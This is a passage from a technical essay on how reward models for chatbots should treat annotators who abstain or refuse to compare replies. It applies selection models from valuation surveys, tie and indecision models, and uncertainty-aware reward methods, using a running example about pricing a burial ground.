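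An instrument can make MAR testable. For the two groups with different skip buttons, a MAR model can match both sets of counts only if 64% of one group and 54% of the other would choose A if everyone answered. Random assignment makes such a difference implausible once the groups are large enough to rule out chance. The developer can then reject MAR, provided that the button didn't change anyone's choice. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) makes the related point that some missing-data models impose restrictions that observed data can contradict.

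The conclusion still depends on the exclusion restriction. If searching through a menu irritates people and makes them more likely to choose B, the same counts could arise without any MNAR answers. Addressing this possibility requires improving the design, for example by repeating the experiment with a different instrument, because a closer fit to the same data wouldn't help.

### Protest responses in valuation surveys

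Environmental economists have worked on this problem for decades because their valuation surveys attract many protest responses. Cho, Yen and colleagues (2008), in *Modeling Willingness to Pay for Land Conservation Easements*, recount that early studies discarded these responses. One justification was that a person who bids zero because they feel entitled to the good hasn't told the researcher its value. That is true, but the people who remain may not be representative. In Cho and colleagues' survey in North Carolina, 31% of the bids were protests, and people whose main home was in the county protested more often (36%) than owners of second homes (22%).

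Collins and Rosenberger (2007), in *Protest Adjustments in the Valuation of Watershed Restoration Using Payment Card Data*, report the largest correction. They asked households near the Cheat River in West Virginia for a one-time donation to clean up acid drainage from mines. A protester was someone who supported the clean-up but thought that someone else should pay or that it could never raise enough money. Their selection model used 170 people who offered money and 44 protesters, and left out people who couldn't afford to give or thought acid drainage wasn't the problem.

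The estimated correlation was 0.86, so people who placed a higher value on the river were more likely to name an amount. Adding the selection equation lowered the mean value among people who offered money from $97.61 to $24.39, and gave protesters a mean of $10.09. Collins and Rosenberger describe the higher figure as a 300% overestimate caused by selection bias.

That figure needs careful interpretation because both means describe people who did answer. Those people had offered $126 on average, and about two-thirds of them had offered at least $50. A selection model would normally change the estimate for the people who are missing, but this one cut the value for people who answered to a fraction of what they had stated. Collins and Rosenberger attribute this to respondents inflating their hypothetical donations, which is plausible, but the survey had no real payments to compare with.

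How protesters were treated made much less difference. The corrected mean for the whole sample was $16.57. Giving each protester the average value raised it to about $19, and giving each one zero lowered it to about $15. The 300% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much deleting refusals would distort a reward margin.

The exclusion restriction in this study is also weak. Collins and Rosenberger didn't randomise any variables, and they dropped variables from the equations when their estimated effects were statistically weak. As a result, their model allows the belief that acid pollution was widespread in the state to affect whether people protested but not how much they valued the clean-up. It's implausible that this belief has no effect on value.

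Estimates of the bias vary across studies in size and even in direction. Collins and Rosenberger note that two earlier studies with similar models, one of them by Brox, Kumar and Stollery, found much smaller effects. In *Does exclusion of protest zeros and warm-glow bidders cause selection bias* (Grammatikopoulou, Olsen and Pouta, 2012), a survey about conserving a Greek wetland, 29% of all responses were protests. Deleting them biased the estimated value downwards, which suggests that the protesters valued the wetland more than the people who answered. Removing the 54% of positive bidders who seemed to be paying for the warm glow of giving had no significant effect.

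The choice of estimator also matters. *The Effect of Protest Votes on the Estimates of Willingness to Pay* (Strazzera, Genius and colleagues, 2001) compared Heckman's two-step method with full maximum likelihood on data about forest recreation, where people could state any amount. The two-step method suffered from collinearity, meaning that its correction term was almost a combination of variables already in the regression, so the regression could not separate their effects. Maximum likelihood was harder to compute but performed better. In this case, ignoring the protests would have biased the estimates upwards.

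Maximum likelihood can't make up for a lack of information in the data. Calia and Strazzera (1999), in *A Sample Selection Model for Protest Non-Response Votes in Contingent Valuation Analyses*, warn that the likelihood can be nearly flat, meaning that very different parameter values fit the data almost equally well. In some cases their confidence intervals for the selection effect were too wide to show whether there was any bias. They would still use the selection model, because dropping the protesters narrows the interval only by ignoring a real source of uncertainty. This seems right for reward margins too, since an interval that includes zero, though awkward for a developer, is better than a confident estimate with the wrong sign.

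### Hidden opinions and abstaining legislators

In political surveys, people sometimes say "don't know" to avoid revealing an opinion. The political scientist Adam Berinsky examined this in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (1999), using a 1992 US election survey that asked about government efforts to integrate schools. His selection model indicated that some opponents of integration were concealing their views by answering "don't know", so the polls overstated support. As a check, he applied the same approach to polls before New York City's 1989 mayoral election, in which David Dinkins became the city's first Black mayor. The resulting predictions were more accurate than the raw poll figures.

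In *Who are the ‘Don’t Knows’?*, Naylor and O'Loughlin (2021) describe similar behaviour in ten surveys from conflict-affected parts of the former Soviet Union. They find that many common treatments of missing data don't suit answers that people withhold for this reason.

These cases suggest that an annotator might see nothing wrong with naming a price but worry that choosing reply A will look callous to a reviewer. If such annotators skip, some abstainers favour A, and deleting their abstentions understates support for A, the opposite of the bias in the running example. Telling annotators that nobody will review individual choices on a topic might reduce this kind of skipping, and a developer could randomise who receives that assurance to see whether it changes the split between replies.

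Legislatures provide a closer parallel to annotation, because the same people make many recorded choices. Political scientists use legislators' votes to place them on a political scale, assuming that each legislator votes for whichever option is closer to their own position. Rosas and Shomer (2008), in *Models of nonresponse in legislative politics*, point out that the standard methods assume abstentions are ignorable. They extended the model to cover abstaining and voting together, and applied it to two assemblies where earlier research gave reasons to doubt that assumption. Luque and Sosa (2022), in *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies*, reviewed two decades of research on these voting models and found that few studies consider abstentions.

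In *No News Is News*, Rosas, Shomer and Haptonstahl (2015) added the explanation that legislators abstain because they answer to competing principals. A party leader may want one vote and the legislator's home region another, and abstaining avoids offending either. Rosas and colleagues found that modelling such patterns can improve the estimates considerably. They advise deciding on theoretical grounds whether to do so, because measures of fit can't be used to choose between the models.

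Annotators may also skip a comparison because they face competing demands. The guidelines may favour the more helpful reply, which names a price, while the annotator's community would expect the reply that declines. If this explains the skips, they should be most common where the guidelines conflict with the annotator's own values, and a developer can check this using the annotator's other answers.

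### Using these models on preference data

Annotation has some advantages over these surveys. A pollster may know almost nothing about a person who never responds, but a developer has the full text of every skipped comparison and often hundreds of other choices by the same annotator. Suppose someone skips the burial-ground comparison but has favoured the more reverent reply in 36 of 40 comparisons about funerals and shrines. Those choices are good evidence of which way they lean on the skipped one, provided the dataset keeps a stable identifier for each annotator. Randomising a button or a pay rate is also much cheaper on a labelling platform than in a postal survey.

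The sizes and signs of the biases in these surveys don't carry over to preference data. Protesters in West Virginia placed less value on the river than people who answered, while protesters in Greece apparently placed more value on the wetland. Many survey protesters objected to paying, whereas an annotator who refuses on principle objects to comparing. A developer therefore has to estimate $\rho$ on the contested prompts themselves rather than take it from a survey or from prompts about recipes.

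Another difference concerns the selection model's assumption that the people it corrects for have a preference. Collins and Rosenberger assumed that each protester placed some positive value on the river, and the equation for $Y$ likewise assigns every abstainer a choice they would have made. If both replies name a price, the model will still produce an estimate, with a confidence interval, of how the abstainers would have split, even though many of them may have no preference.

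## Modelling abstention as a third response

A selection model treats an abstention as an unobserved choice between A and B. An abstention likelihood instead treats abstaining as a third possible response with its own probability, so it doesn't need to assume that every abstainer has a preference. If 50 of 100 annotators refuse to compare two prices for a burial ground, a model with this likelihood can predict a 50% refusal rate without assuming how the refusers would have chosen.

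### Three scores and a loss

The usual version gives each response a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{S_k}}{e^{S_A} + e^{S_B} + e^{S_0}}, \qquad k \in \{A, B, 0\}$$

Here 0 stands for abstaining. In a neural reward model, $S_A$ and $S_B$ can be the two rewards, and $S_0$ can be an extra output computed from the prompt and both replies. The loss for each comparison is $-\log P(k)$, where $k$ is the annotator's response, so abstentions now contribute to the total loss.

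Suppose the network gives reply A a reward of 1, reply B a reward of 0 and abstention a score of 0.5. The probabilities that the annotator chooses A, chooses B or abstains are then 50.6%, 18.6% and 30.7%. If the annotator abstains, the loss is 1.18, and the training step raises the abstention score in proportion to 0.69 and lowers the rewards of A and B in proportion to 0.51 and 0.19.

The refusal has changed both rewards, so it might seem that the refusals now correct the reward margin. But they need not. In the running example, 32 annotators choose A, 18 choose B and 50 refuse. Rewards of 0.58 and 0 with an abstention score of 1.02 reproduce those shares exactly, and the margin of 0.58 is the one that deletion gives. In a softmax, the odds of A against B depend only on $S_A$ and $S_B$. With margin $m$ and $a = \log(e^{S_A}+e^{S_B}) - S_0$, the loss therefore splits into two parts:

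$$\text{answer: } -\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(\pm m), \qquad\quad \text{abstention: } -\log\sigma(-a)$$

The sign is plus if the annotator chose A and minus if they chose B. If the abstention score can take any value for each pair, training can fit $a$ to the abstention rate and $m$ to the answers alone. The developer gains a predictor of refusals, which may be useful later, but the margin keeps whatever bias deletion would have caused. (Abstentions can still affect it indirectly if the outputs share layers of the network.)

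To learn about rewards from abstentions, the developer has to link the abstention score to the rewards, and any such link assumes a particular reason why annotators abstain.

### Tie models

The tie models of Davidson and of Rao and Kupper assume that people abstain because the options are nearly equal. Davidson's is a softmax with scores $m/2$, $-m/2$ and a constant, $\log\nu$:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{m/2}}{e^{m/2}+e^{-m/2}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{m/2}+e^{-m/2}+\nu}$$

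Rao and Kupper instead require the margin to exceed a threshold, so that $P(A) = \sigma(m - \log\theta)$, $P(B) = \sigma(-m-\log\theta)$, and ties have the remaining probability. In both models the abstention rate depends only on the margin. It is highest when the margin is zero and falls as the margin grows in either direction.

The model is a reasonable description of someone choosing between two lentil soup recipes. If 10% of annotators abstain when the recipes are equally good, $\nu$ is 0.22, and the model predicts that 7% will abstain at a margin of 2 and 3% at a margin of 4.

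With the same $\nu$, no margin can produce the 50% refusal rate on the burial-ground prompt. The best fit moves the margin towards zero, from 0.58 to 0.31, which is close to the 0.28 that half-votes give. If the refusers would have split 10 to 40, the correct margin is −0.32, so the fitted margin still has the wrong sign. Raising $\nu$ for this prompt until the model predicts 50% refusals brings the margin back to 0.58. A tie model fails most badly for an annotator who refuses because they find reply A appalling, since it treats the refusal as evidence that A is about as good as B.

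Roboticists adopted tie models for teaching robots from comparisons. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis, adds an "About Equal" answer for people comparing two robot trajectories. Its model assumes that people have a minimum perceivable difference, and reduces to the ordinary two-answer softmax when that difference is zero. "About Equal" covers less than "I don't know", because a person may be unable to judge two trajectories that differ greatly.

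Many newer methods still allow only two answers. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a Bradley-Terry model in which the robot can assume, for each question, that the person ignored certain features. This accounts for limited attention, but a person who can't decide still has to pick a trajectory.

### Scores for five reasons

McElfresh and colleagues defined scores for five possible causes of indecision. In the table, $u(A)$ is the person's utility for option A, $u_n(A)$ is the part of that utility that comes from feature $n$, and $\lambda$ is a threshold. The score for choosing B is the score for choosing A with the options swapped.

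| People abstain when | Score for choosing A | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| The difference is small | $u(A)-u(B)$ | $\lambda$ |
| The difference is large | $u(A)-u(B)$ | $2\lvert u(A)-u(B)\rvert-\lambda$ |
| Both options are bad | $u(A)$ | $\lambda$ |
| Both options are good | $u(A)-u(B)$ | $\max\{u(A),u(B)\}-\lambda$ |
| Neither option is better on every feature | $\min_n\,[u_n(A)-u_n(B)]$ | $\lambda$ |

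The row for two good options follows the proof in the paper's appendix. The scores printed in the main text, $u(A)$ and $2\min\{u(A),u(B)\}-\lambda$, are different and don't match the description there. With a threshold of 1 and utilities of 5 and 2, both options clear the threshold, so a person without noise should abstain. But the printed scores are 5 for choosing A and 3 for abstaining, so the person would choose A.

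The small-difference row is Davidson's tie model with a margin of $2(u(A)-u(B))$.

With the "both bad" scores, the predicted abstention rate depends on the level of the rewards as well as the difference between them. With $\lambda = 0$, the rate is 3.5% for rewards of 3 and 2 and almost 100% for rewards of −40 and −41. Bradley-Terry can't distinguish these two pairs because it uses only the difference, which is 1 in both. Abstentions can therefore provide information about how good the replies are relative to the threshold.

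Refusal on principle doesn't fit any single row. When an annotator who strongly prefers reply B refuses to compare it with reply A, the refusal looks like the large-difference case, which McElfresh and colleagues call counterintuitive and include for completeness. If both replies put a price on the land, the same annotator's refusal looks like the case of two bad options. A score for principled refusal would have to depend on both the content of the replies and the annotator, for example on whether either reply puts a price on the land and whether the annotator considers the land sacred.

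### Which scores fit people's choices

McElfresh and colleagues tested the five accounts in a second, larger kidney survey. Attention checks left 132 people in a group that could flip a coin and 132 in a group that had to choose a patient. Each person compared 40 pairs of patients with random ages, drinking habits and numbers of dependants. The researchers dropped 26 people from the coin group because they never flipped. For everyone else, they fitted each model to 20 responses and tested it on the other 20.

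The table shows how many people each model fitted best. The last column gives the median log-likelihood per test response in the coin group. Higher is better, and assigning equal probability to all three responses scores −1.10.

| Model | Best fit, coin allowed (106 people) | Best fit, forced choice (132 people) | Median test fit, coin allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 26 | −0.85 |
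| Large difference | 11 | 31 | −0.90 |
| Both bad | 8 | 1 | −0.88 |
| Both good | 22 | 1 | −0.83 |
| No dominance | 0 | 2 | −0.95 |
| Standard logit | 5 | 4 | −0.90 |
| Random | 1 | 6 | −1.10 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 | −1.15 |

No single model fits best for most of the coin group, and McElfresh and colleagues conclude that different people are indecisive for different reasons. This conclusion is plausible and counts against using a tie model for everyone. But 20 test responses are very few for classifying individuals. The gap between −0.83 and −0.85 amounts to 0.4 over 20 responses, so the better model makes the data only about 1.5 times as likely. Even if everyone followed the same rule, different models would fit best for different people by chance. Simulating that case would show how much of the variety in the table exceeds what chance would produce.

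It is also unclear how the researchers chose the winning models. The text says they ranked models by fit to the training responses, but the table's caption says test responses. The caption is probably right, because the neural network fitted its training responses almost perfectly (a median of −0.04) and would have won for nearly everyone if the ranking had used them.

In the forced group, where nobody could abstain, the two models based on differences scored −0.47, against −0.55 for the standard logit. McElfresh and colleagues take this as support for modelling indecision even in forced choices. But the difference models may have scored higher partly because they could represent stronger preferences. The fitting procedure restricted the feature weights to between −1 and 1, and for the same weights, scores of $u(A)-u(B)$ and $u(B)-u(A)$ give twice the log-odds of scores $u(A)$ and $u(B)$.

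Allowing for several reasons for indecision did little to improve predictions for a population. After training on responses from 100 people in the coin group, the small-difference model scored −0.87 on test responses, a mixture of two indecision models scored −0.88, and the neural network scored −0.77. With only 20 people in the training data, the mixture scored −0.86 and the neural network overfitted badly, scoring −1.55.

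### What people do when they can't abstain

McElfresh and colleagues also propose a model of forced choice. A person first draws one of the three responses, with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_0$. If the draw is an abstention, then with probability $q$ they draw again until they get a choice, and otherwise they guess. This gives

$$P_{\text{forced}}(A) = p_A + p_0\left[q\,\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B} + \frac{1-q}{2}\right] = q\,\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B} + (1-q)\left(p_A + \frac{p_0}{2}\right)$$

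The equation printed in the paper swaps $q$ and $1-q$. For the burial ground with $q = 0.8$, the formula above predicts that 62.6% of a forced group would choose A, while the printed one predicts 58.4%. If the printed equation is fitted to data, its $q$ is therefore the probability of guessing.

Under the corrected formula, the model combines the two treatments criticised earlier. It gives the same share for A as deleting abstentions when $q = 1$ (64%) and the same share as half-votes when $q = 0$ (57%). No value of $q$ can produce a forced-choice group in which 42% choose A. The model therefore assumes that abstainers do not lean the opposite way from people who answer, and a randomised forced-choice group can test this assumption.

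### Priorities that conflict

Flanigan and Si derive abstention from conflict within one person. Each person has several priorities, such as candour and kindness, with weights $\omega_j$ that add up to 1. In the simplest version, each priority corresponds to one feature of the options. If $\Delta_j$ is how much better A does than B on priority $j$, the evidence for each option is

$$s_A = \sum_j \omega_j \max(\Delta_j, 0), \qquad s_B = \sum_j \omega_j \max(-\Delta_j, 0)$$

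An ordinary utility model uses only the difference between these sums. Flanigan and Si also use the total, $v = s_A + s_B$, and add two thresholds. If $v$ is below $\tau_1$, little is at stake and the person is indifferent. If $v$ is at least $\tau_1$ but the difference is less than a fraction $\tau_2$ of $v$, the person is in conflict. Otherwise they have a preference.

Suppose the evidence is 0.40 for the candid reply about the poem written for a dying father and 0.35 for the warm one. For two soup recipes, it is 0.05 and 0.02. A tie model would treat the two pairs much alike because the differences, 0.05 and 0.03, are similar. With both thresholds at 0.25, however, the person is in conflict over the replies and indifferent between the recipes.

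Responses are noisy. When $v$ is above the first threshold,

$$P(A) = \sigma\big(\beta(s_A - s_B - \tau_2 v)\big), \qquad P(B) = \sigma\big(\beta(s_B - s_A - \tau_2 v)\big)$$

and the rest of the probability goes to reporting conflict. This is Rao and Kupper's model with a threshold that widens as more is at stake. With $\beta = 10$, the value in Flanigan and Si's simulations, the person reports conflict about the poem 71% of the time. When both thresholds are zero, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

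Some evidence suggests that people experience such conflict. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews in which people each talked through three kidney allocation choices. Eighteen people showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard, and eight showed signs on two or more choices.

Flanigan and Si's first simulation tested what happens when indecisive people have to choose. A learner asked simulated people to compare candidates described by five features, assuming that their choices followed the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The researchers repeated this for 40 sets of true weights, with both thresholds at 0.25. The table shows how much utility the learned rule lost. The average loss is a share of the typical range of utility in a decision, and the worst-case loss is a share of the largest possible range.

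| How indecisive people chose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, so forced choice may be good enough for a developer who cares about typical prompts. The worst cases are much more worrying, particularly when people share a bias that guides their choices when they are undecided. Always picking the shorter reply when undecided would be a similar bias, though the simulation didn't include it.

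In the second simulation, people could report indecision and the learner could use the reports. With both thresholds at 0.4, Flanigan and Si measured the error in the weights after 100 questions, on a scale where the maximum is 2:

| Treatment of indecision | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Learner uses the reports | 0.014 |
| Idealised forced choice, where everyone follows Bradley-Terry | 0.16 |
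| Learner drops indecisive answers | 0.34 |

The learner that used the reports of indecision needed about 25 questions to bring the error below 0.05. Raising the thresholds to 0.6 increased the error to 0.62 for the learner that dropped indecisive answers, while the learner that used them had an error of 0.012. Dropping these answers also keeps only the questions on which the person was decisive, so the learner might never reach the right weights, however many questions it asked. Merging conflict and indifference into one "can't decide" response or making the learner estimate the thresholds made almost no difference. Idealised forced choice did better only when the thresholds were so high that people were indecisive about most things.

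These gains are probably larger than a developer would see. Flanigan and Si warn that real people may overuse the indecision option to avoid effort, whereas their simulated people report honestly, with some noise. They also note that the learner picked each question for its expected information, and that randomly chosen comparisons might produce fewer useful reports of indecision. This second caveat applies to most preference datasets, because their comparisons are fixed.

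The simulation is also favourable because the boundary between indifference and the other responses has no noise, so the learner can infer with certainty from every response which side of the threshold $v$ is on. Real annotators are unlikely to be so exact. The learner also knows the form of the response model and has five weights to estimate, far fewer than a neural reward model has.

Some priorities remain hidden even if people report indecision perfectly. Flanigan and Si give an example with two equal goods to share between two people, one of them a relative of the person deciding. The decider mostly wants each person to get one good, but slightly favours family. When they are asked about one good on its own, their wish for equality gives them no reason to choose either person, because it depends on who gets the other good. Their answers reveal only the family preference, and a standard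 learner gives both goods to the relative. Similarly, an annotator who wants a chatbot to treat every faith's burial grounds alike can't express that in a single comparison.

### Incomparability in reinforcement learning

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, model a similar conflict for an expert who compares two trajectories, such as two ways of driving a car. The expert can prefer either one, call them equivalent, or call them incomparable. They represent utility as a list of numbers, one for each objective, such as speed or safety. They model only incomparability caused by conflicting objectives, which they distinguish from incomparability caused by missing information, an ambiguous request or irrationality.

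They require a model to behave sensibly in extreme cases:

- If one trajectory is vastly better on every objective, the most likely response is to prefer it.
- If the trajectories are equal on every objective, the most likely response is "equivalent".
- If each is vastly better on some objective, the most likely response is "incomparable".

Their model is a softmax over four scores. With two objectives, on which the trajectories differ by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the scores are

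$$\frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2}, \qquad -\frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2}, \qquad \alpha, \qquad \gamma\,\frac{\lvert\delta_1-\delta_2\rvert}{\sqrt2} + \beta$$

for preferring the first, preferring the second, equivalence and incomparability. Here $\beta$ is the expert's general tendency to say "incomparable", and $\gamma$ is their sensitivity to conflict. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, two identical options get "equivalent" 48% of the time and "incomparable" 17% of the time. If one option is 4 points better on the first objective and 4 points worse on the second, "incomparable" rises to 78%. With a single objective and no incomparability, the model is Davidson's tie model, and removing ties as well gives Bradley-Terry.

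The incomparability score measures how unevenly two options differ across the objectives, even when every objective favours the same option. With more than three objectives, no value of $\gamma$ satisfies the three requirements and also makes preference more likely than incomparability whenever one option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

Drago and colleagues prove that no model meeting their three requirements can have a loss that is convex in the utility differences for all four responses. The loss for an "incomparable" label has to be low when A is far ahead on speed and far behind on safety, low in the reverse case, and higher in between, where the options are equal, so it can't be convex. Training may therefore stop at a solution that is only locally best. Their error bound for such solutions includes a term that grows with the frequency of incomparable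 pairs and doesn't shrink with more data. Neural reward models already have non-convex losses, so this result matters more for simple linear models.

Even with unlimited data, the labels fully identify only the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, the labels also identify each one, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the labels equally well. The sum is enough to find the best behaviour if all objectives count equally, but a learned "kindness" score may not measure kindness.

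In the experiment, a simulated expert labelled 5,000 pairs of trajectories from a small grid world in each of ten runs. With two objectives, the method recovered both well, apart from constant shifts. With three, it wrongly attributed part of the penalty for approaching obstacles to the other two. The expert's labels came from the same model that the researchers then fitted, so the experiment doesn't test whether people respond this way.

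Drago and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues as evidence about people. Participants who could defer a decision chose more consistently than those who had to choose. A model that allowed for incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than one that assumed rational choice.

### How a wrong reason biases the reward

All these models assume a reason why people abstain, and a wrong assumption can bias the reward substantially. The table shows several of them fitted to the burial-ground responses. For the small-difference and large-difference models, the threshold comes from ordinary prompts on which 10% of people abstain when the replies are equally good.

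| Assumed reason | Reward margin |
|---|---|
| None (free abstention score) | +0.58 |
| Small difference | +0.31 |
| Large difference | +1.84 |
| Both replies bad | +0.58, with lower rewards for both |

In the last row, the margin stays the same but the reward levels change. The model scores reply A 3.6 points lower, and reply B 4.2 points lower, than either recipe in a pair with evenly split votes and 2% abstentions. These lower scores would be right if annotators abstained because they thought both replies were bad. But if they abstained because the question offended them, reply B might be exactly what they wanted the chatbot to write, and a developer who compared raw rewards across prompts would wrongly conclude that it was a poor reply.

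Each of these models gives the reply with more votes the higher reward, so none of the margins is negative, although the correct margin would be negative if the refusers split 10 to 40. Getting the sign right requires separate groups of annotators. A model with separate margins for those who hold the site sacred and those who don't gives A 42% overall, but this result depends on the assumption, also used in weighting, that refusers would choose like the people in their group who answered.

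Pooling abstentions made for different reasons can also distort comparisons that nobody refuses on principle. Suppose a developer fits one tie model to questions about recipes and burial grounds together, and the shared $\nu$ predicts 30% abstentions for equally good replies. If a recipe pair gets 60 votes for one reply, 30 for the other and only 10 abstentions, the model fits the low abstention count by placing the replies further apart. The estimated margin rises from 0.69 to 0.89 only because other annotators objected to questions about burial grounds.

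### Data that would tell the reasons apart

The five accounts by McElfresh and colleagues differ on which pairs people will skip. The table gives predicted abstention rates for four pairs of replies that annotators could judge on two qualities, with $\lambda = 1$ for the two difference models and $\lambda = 0$ for the rest. In the last column, each reply is 4 points better than the other on a different quality, and their total utilities are equal.

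| Model | Both bad, equal | Both good, equal | One good, one bad | Each better in one way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 58% | 58% | 5% | 58% |
| Large difference | 16% | 16% | 95% | 16% |
| Both bad | 79% | 6% | 12% | 33% |
| Both good | 6% | 79% | 12% | 33% |
| No dominance | 33% | 33% | 12% | 96% |

A developer can look for these patterns by having annotators rate each reply separately on qualities such as candour and kindness, then checking which pairs annotators skip. The ratings should come from a separate task or from other annotators, so that the decision to skip doesn't influence the ratings.

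Refusal on principle needs a different test because it depends on what the prompt is about. The developer can write matched pairs in which one reply names a price and the other declines to, varying only whether the prompt concerns a used car or a burial ground. If the replies get similar ratings in both versions but annotators skip the burial ground version far more often, none of the five scores explains the difference.

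Identifying each annotator's reasons takes many responses per person, as the kidney survey showed. Drago and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that patterns in repeated choices can distinguish indifference from indecision.

A model that predicts skips accurately could still have the wrong margins, since a free abstention score can match any skip rate. A randomised forced-choice group provides a separate check. The developer fits the model to the opt-out data, uses the forced-choice formula to predict the forced group's answers, and rejects the model if no value of $q$ gives predictions close to those answers. This check works best on pairs where only one reply respects the value at stake, because people with no preference have to invent an answer in the forced group.

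Until such data exist, the safest design gives each reason code its own output. An "equally good" abstention can use a tie score, and "both replies are unacceptable" can use the "both bad" score. "I object to making this comparison" should have a free score that does not depend on the rewards. The model then learns where people object, and the developer does not have to assume what an objection implies about either reply. The developer can use follow-up questions to estimate the preferences of people who refused, where they have any.

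## Deciding what the trained system does with predicted refusals

A model with an abstention likelihood can predict that half of all annotators will refuse to compare the two replies about the burial ground. But if the developer passes only the rewards to the next stage of training, that prediction has no effect on the chatbot. The developer has to decide how the chatbot should respond where people refuse to choose, and train it to respond that way.

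### What the reward leaves out

RLHF usually rewards the chatbot for responses that score well and penalises it for drifting from its starting point. The best possible result has a known form, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, write as

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula has no term for abstention. Suppose the starting model writes replies A and B equally often, and $\beta = 0.1$. Deletion gives a margin of 0.58, so the trained chatbot picks A over B 99.7% of the time. It would do the same if none of the 100 annotators had refused and they had split 64 to 36. Weighting gives a margin of −0.32, so the chatbot would pick A only about 4% of the time.

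Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, similarly complains that existing methods model annotator disagreement while learning the reward, then discard it while training the system. Singha's remedy is to discount rewards where annotators disagree, but it has been tested only with synthetic annotators, in grid worlds and on simulated robots.

### Decisive scores for divided examples

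*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) provides the best earlier evidence that rewards hide disagreement among annotators. The study used individual annotations for 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 12,000 in HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences. Most disagreements reflected taste or an ambiguous request more than carelessness.

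Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. For one model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, the average reward gap between the two replies was 1.57 when annotators agreed, 1.34 when some strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most saw a tie. The model therefore scored strongly disputed pairs more like agreed ones than like ties.

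They also tested whether a small margin at least suggests that annotators are divided. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a divided pair has a smaller margin than an agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Models that predicted a mean and a variance for each reply scored 0.62 and 0.58, and one that predicted the full spread of HelpSteer2 ratings scored 0.65. Even 0.65 is too low to rely on for individual prompts.

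More recent work has improved these distributions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its predicted reward distributions have several peaks more often where human ratings are polarised. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), Fang, Han and colleagues found that comparisons alone can't show how large the uncertainty is in the mean-and-variance approach, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. They added labels for whether each reply clears a low and a high quality bar. Accuracy on RewardBench after training on MultiPref was 71.7% for Bradley-Terry, 73.2% for the mean-and-variance model without these labels, and 82.1% for the best version with them. Another reward model supplied the labels for that version, so some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge.

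All this work concerns disagreement between annotators, not refusal. If 50 annotators choose A and 50 refuse, the answers used to train the model are unanimous.

### Smaller margins and penalised rewards

The simplest way to use a predicted refusal is to shrink the reward margin. If $s(x)$ is the predicted abstention rate for a prompt, averaged over pairs of replies, the developer can train on

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \big(1 - s(x)\big)\, r(x,y)$$

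For the burial ground, $s = 0.5$ and the margin falls from 0.58 to 0.29. With $\beta = 0.1$, the chatbot still picks A 95% of the time. The margin would have to fall to 0.04 to bring that down to 60%. Shrinking also can't correct a margin with the wrong sign, so the developer should correct for selection first.

Even a margin of zero favors the starting model's behavior. Multiplying the rewards by $1-s$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $1-s$, which keeps the chatbot closer to its starting point. If nearly everyone refuses, the chatbot does whatever the starting model did, even though no annotator chose that behavior.

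An alternative is to penalise replies whose rewards are uncertain. Hahami and colleagues derive the rule

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \log E\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

where the average runs over a set of plausible rewards, for example from several reward models. For normally distributed rewards it equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches zero it becomes the lowest reward in the set.

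Suppose eight of ten models give reply A a reward of 1, two give it −1, and all ten give reply B a reward of 0. A's average is 0.6, so averaging favours A. With $\beta = 0.1$ the rule gives A −0.84 and favours B. (The normal approximation gives −2.96, below what any of the models said, so it is a poor choice when opinion is split.)

If those two models stand for people who hold the land sacred, the rule gives those people something close to a veto. That may be right for a burial ground, but the same rule would let a minority who object to eating pork block a bacon recipe. Hahami and colleagues intended the rule to protect against errors in reward models, so their rationale doesn't cover principled objections, which aren't errors.

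*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gives some reason for this kind of caution anyway. In an illustrative example, taking variance into account cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%.

### Several rewards

Averaging loses the division, so a developer could keep several reward functions and train a system on each. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, choose reward functions $r_j$ and weights $\alpha_j$ so that, for every pair, as nearly as possible,

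$$\sum_j \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,A) > r_j(x,B)\big] = \text{share of annotators who prefer A}$$

They assume every annotator prefers one reply in every pair, so they don't account for the 50 who refused. If trained on the recorded answers, the set would give 64% of its weight to rewards that favour naming a price.

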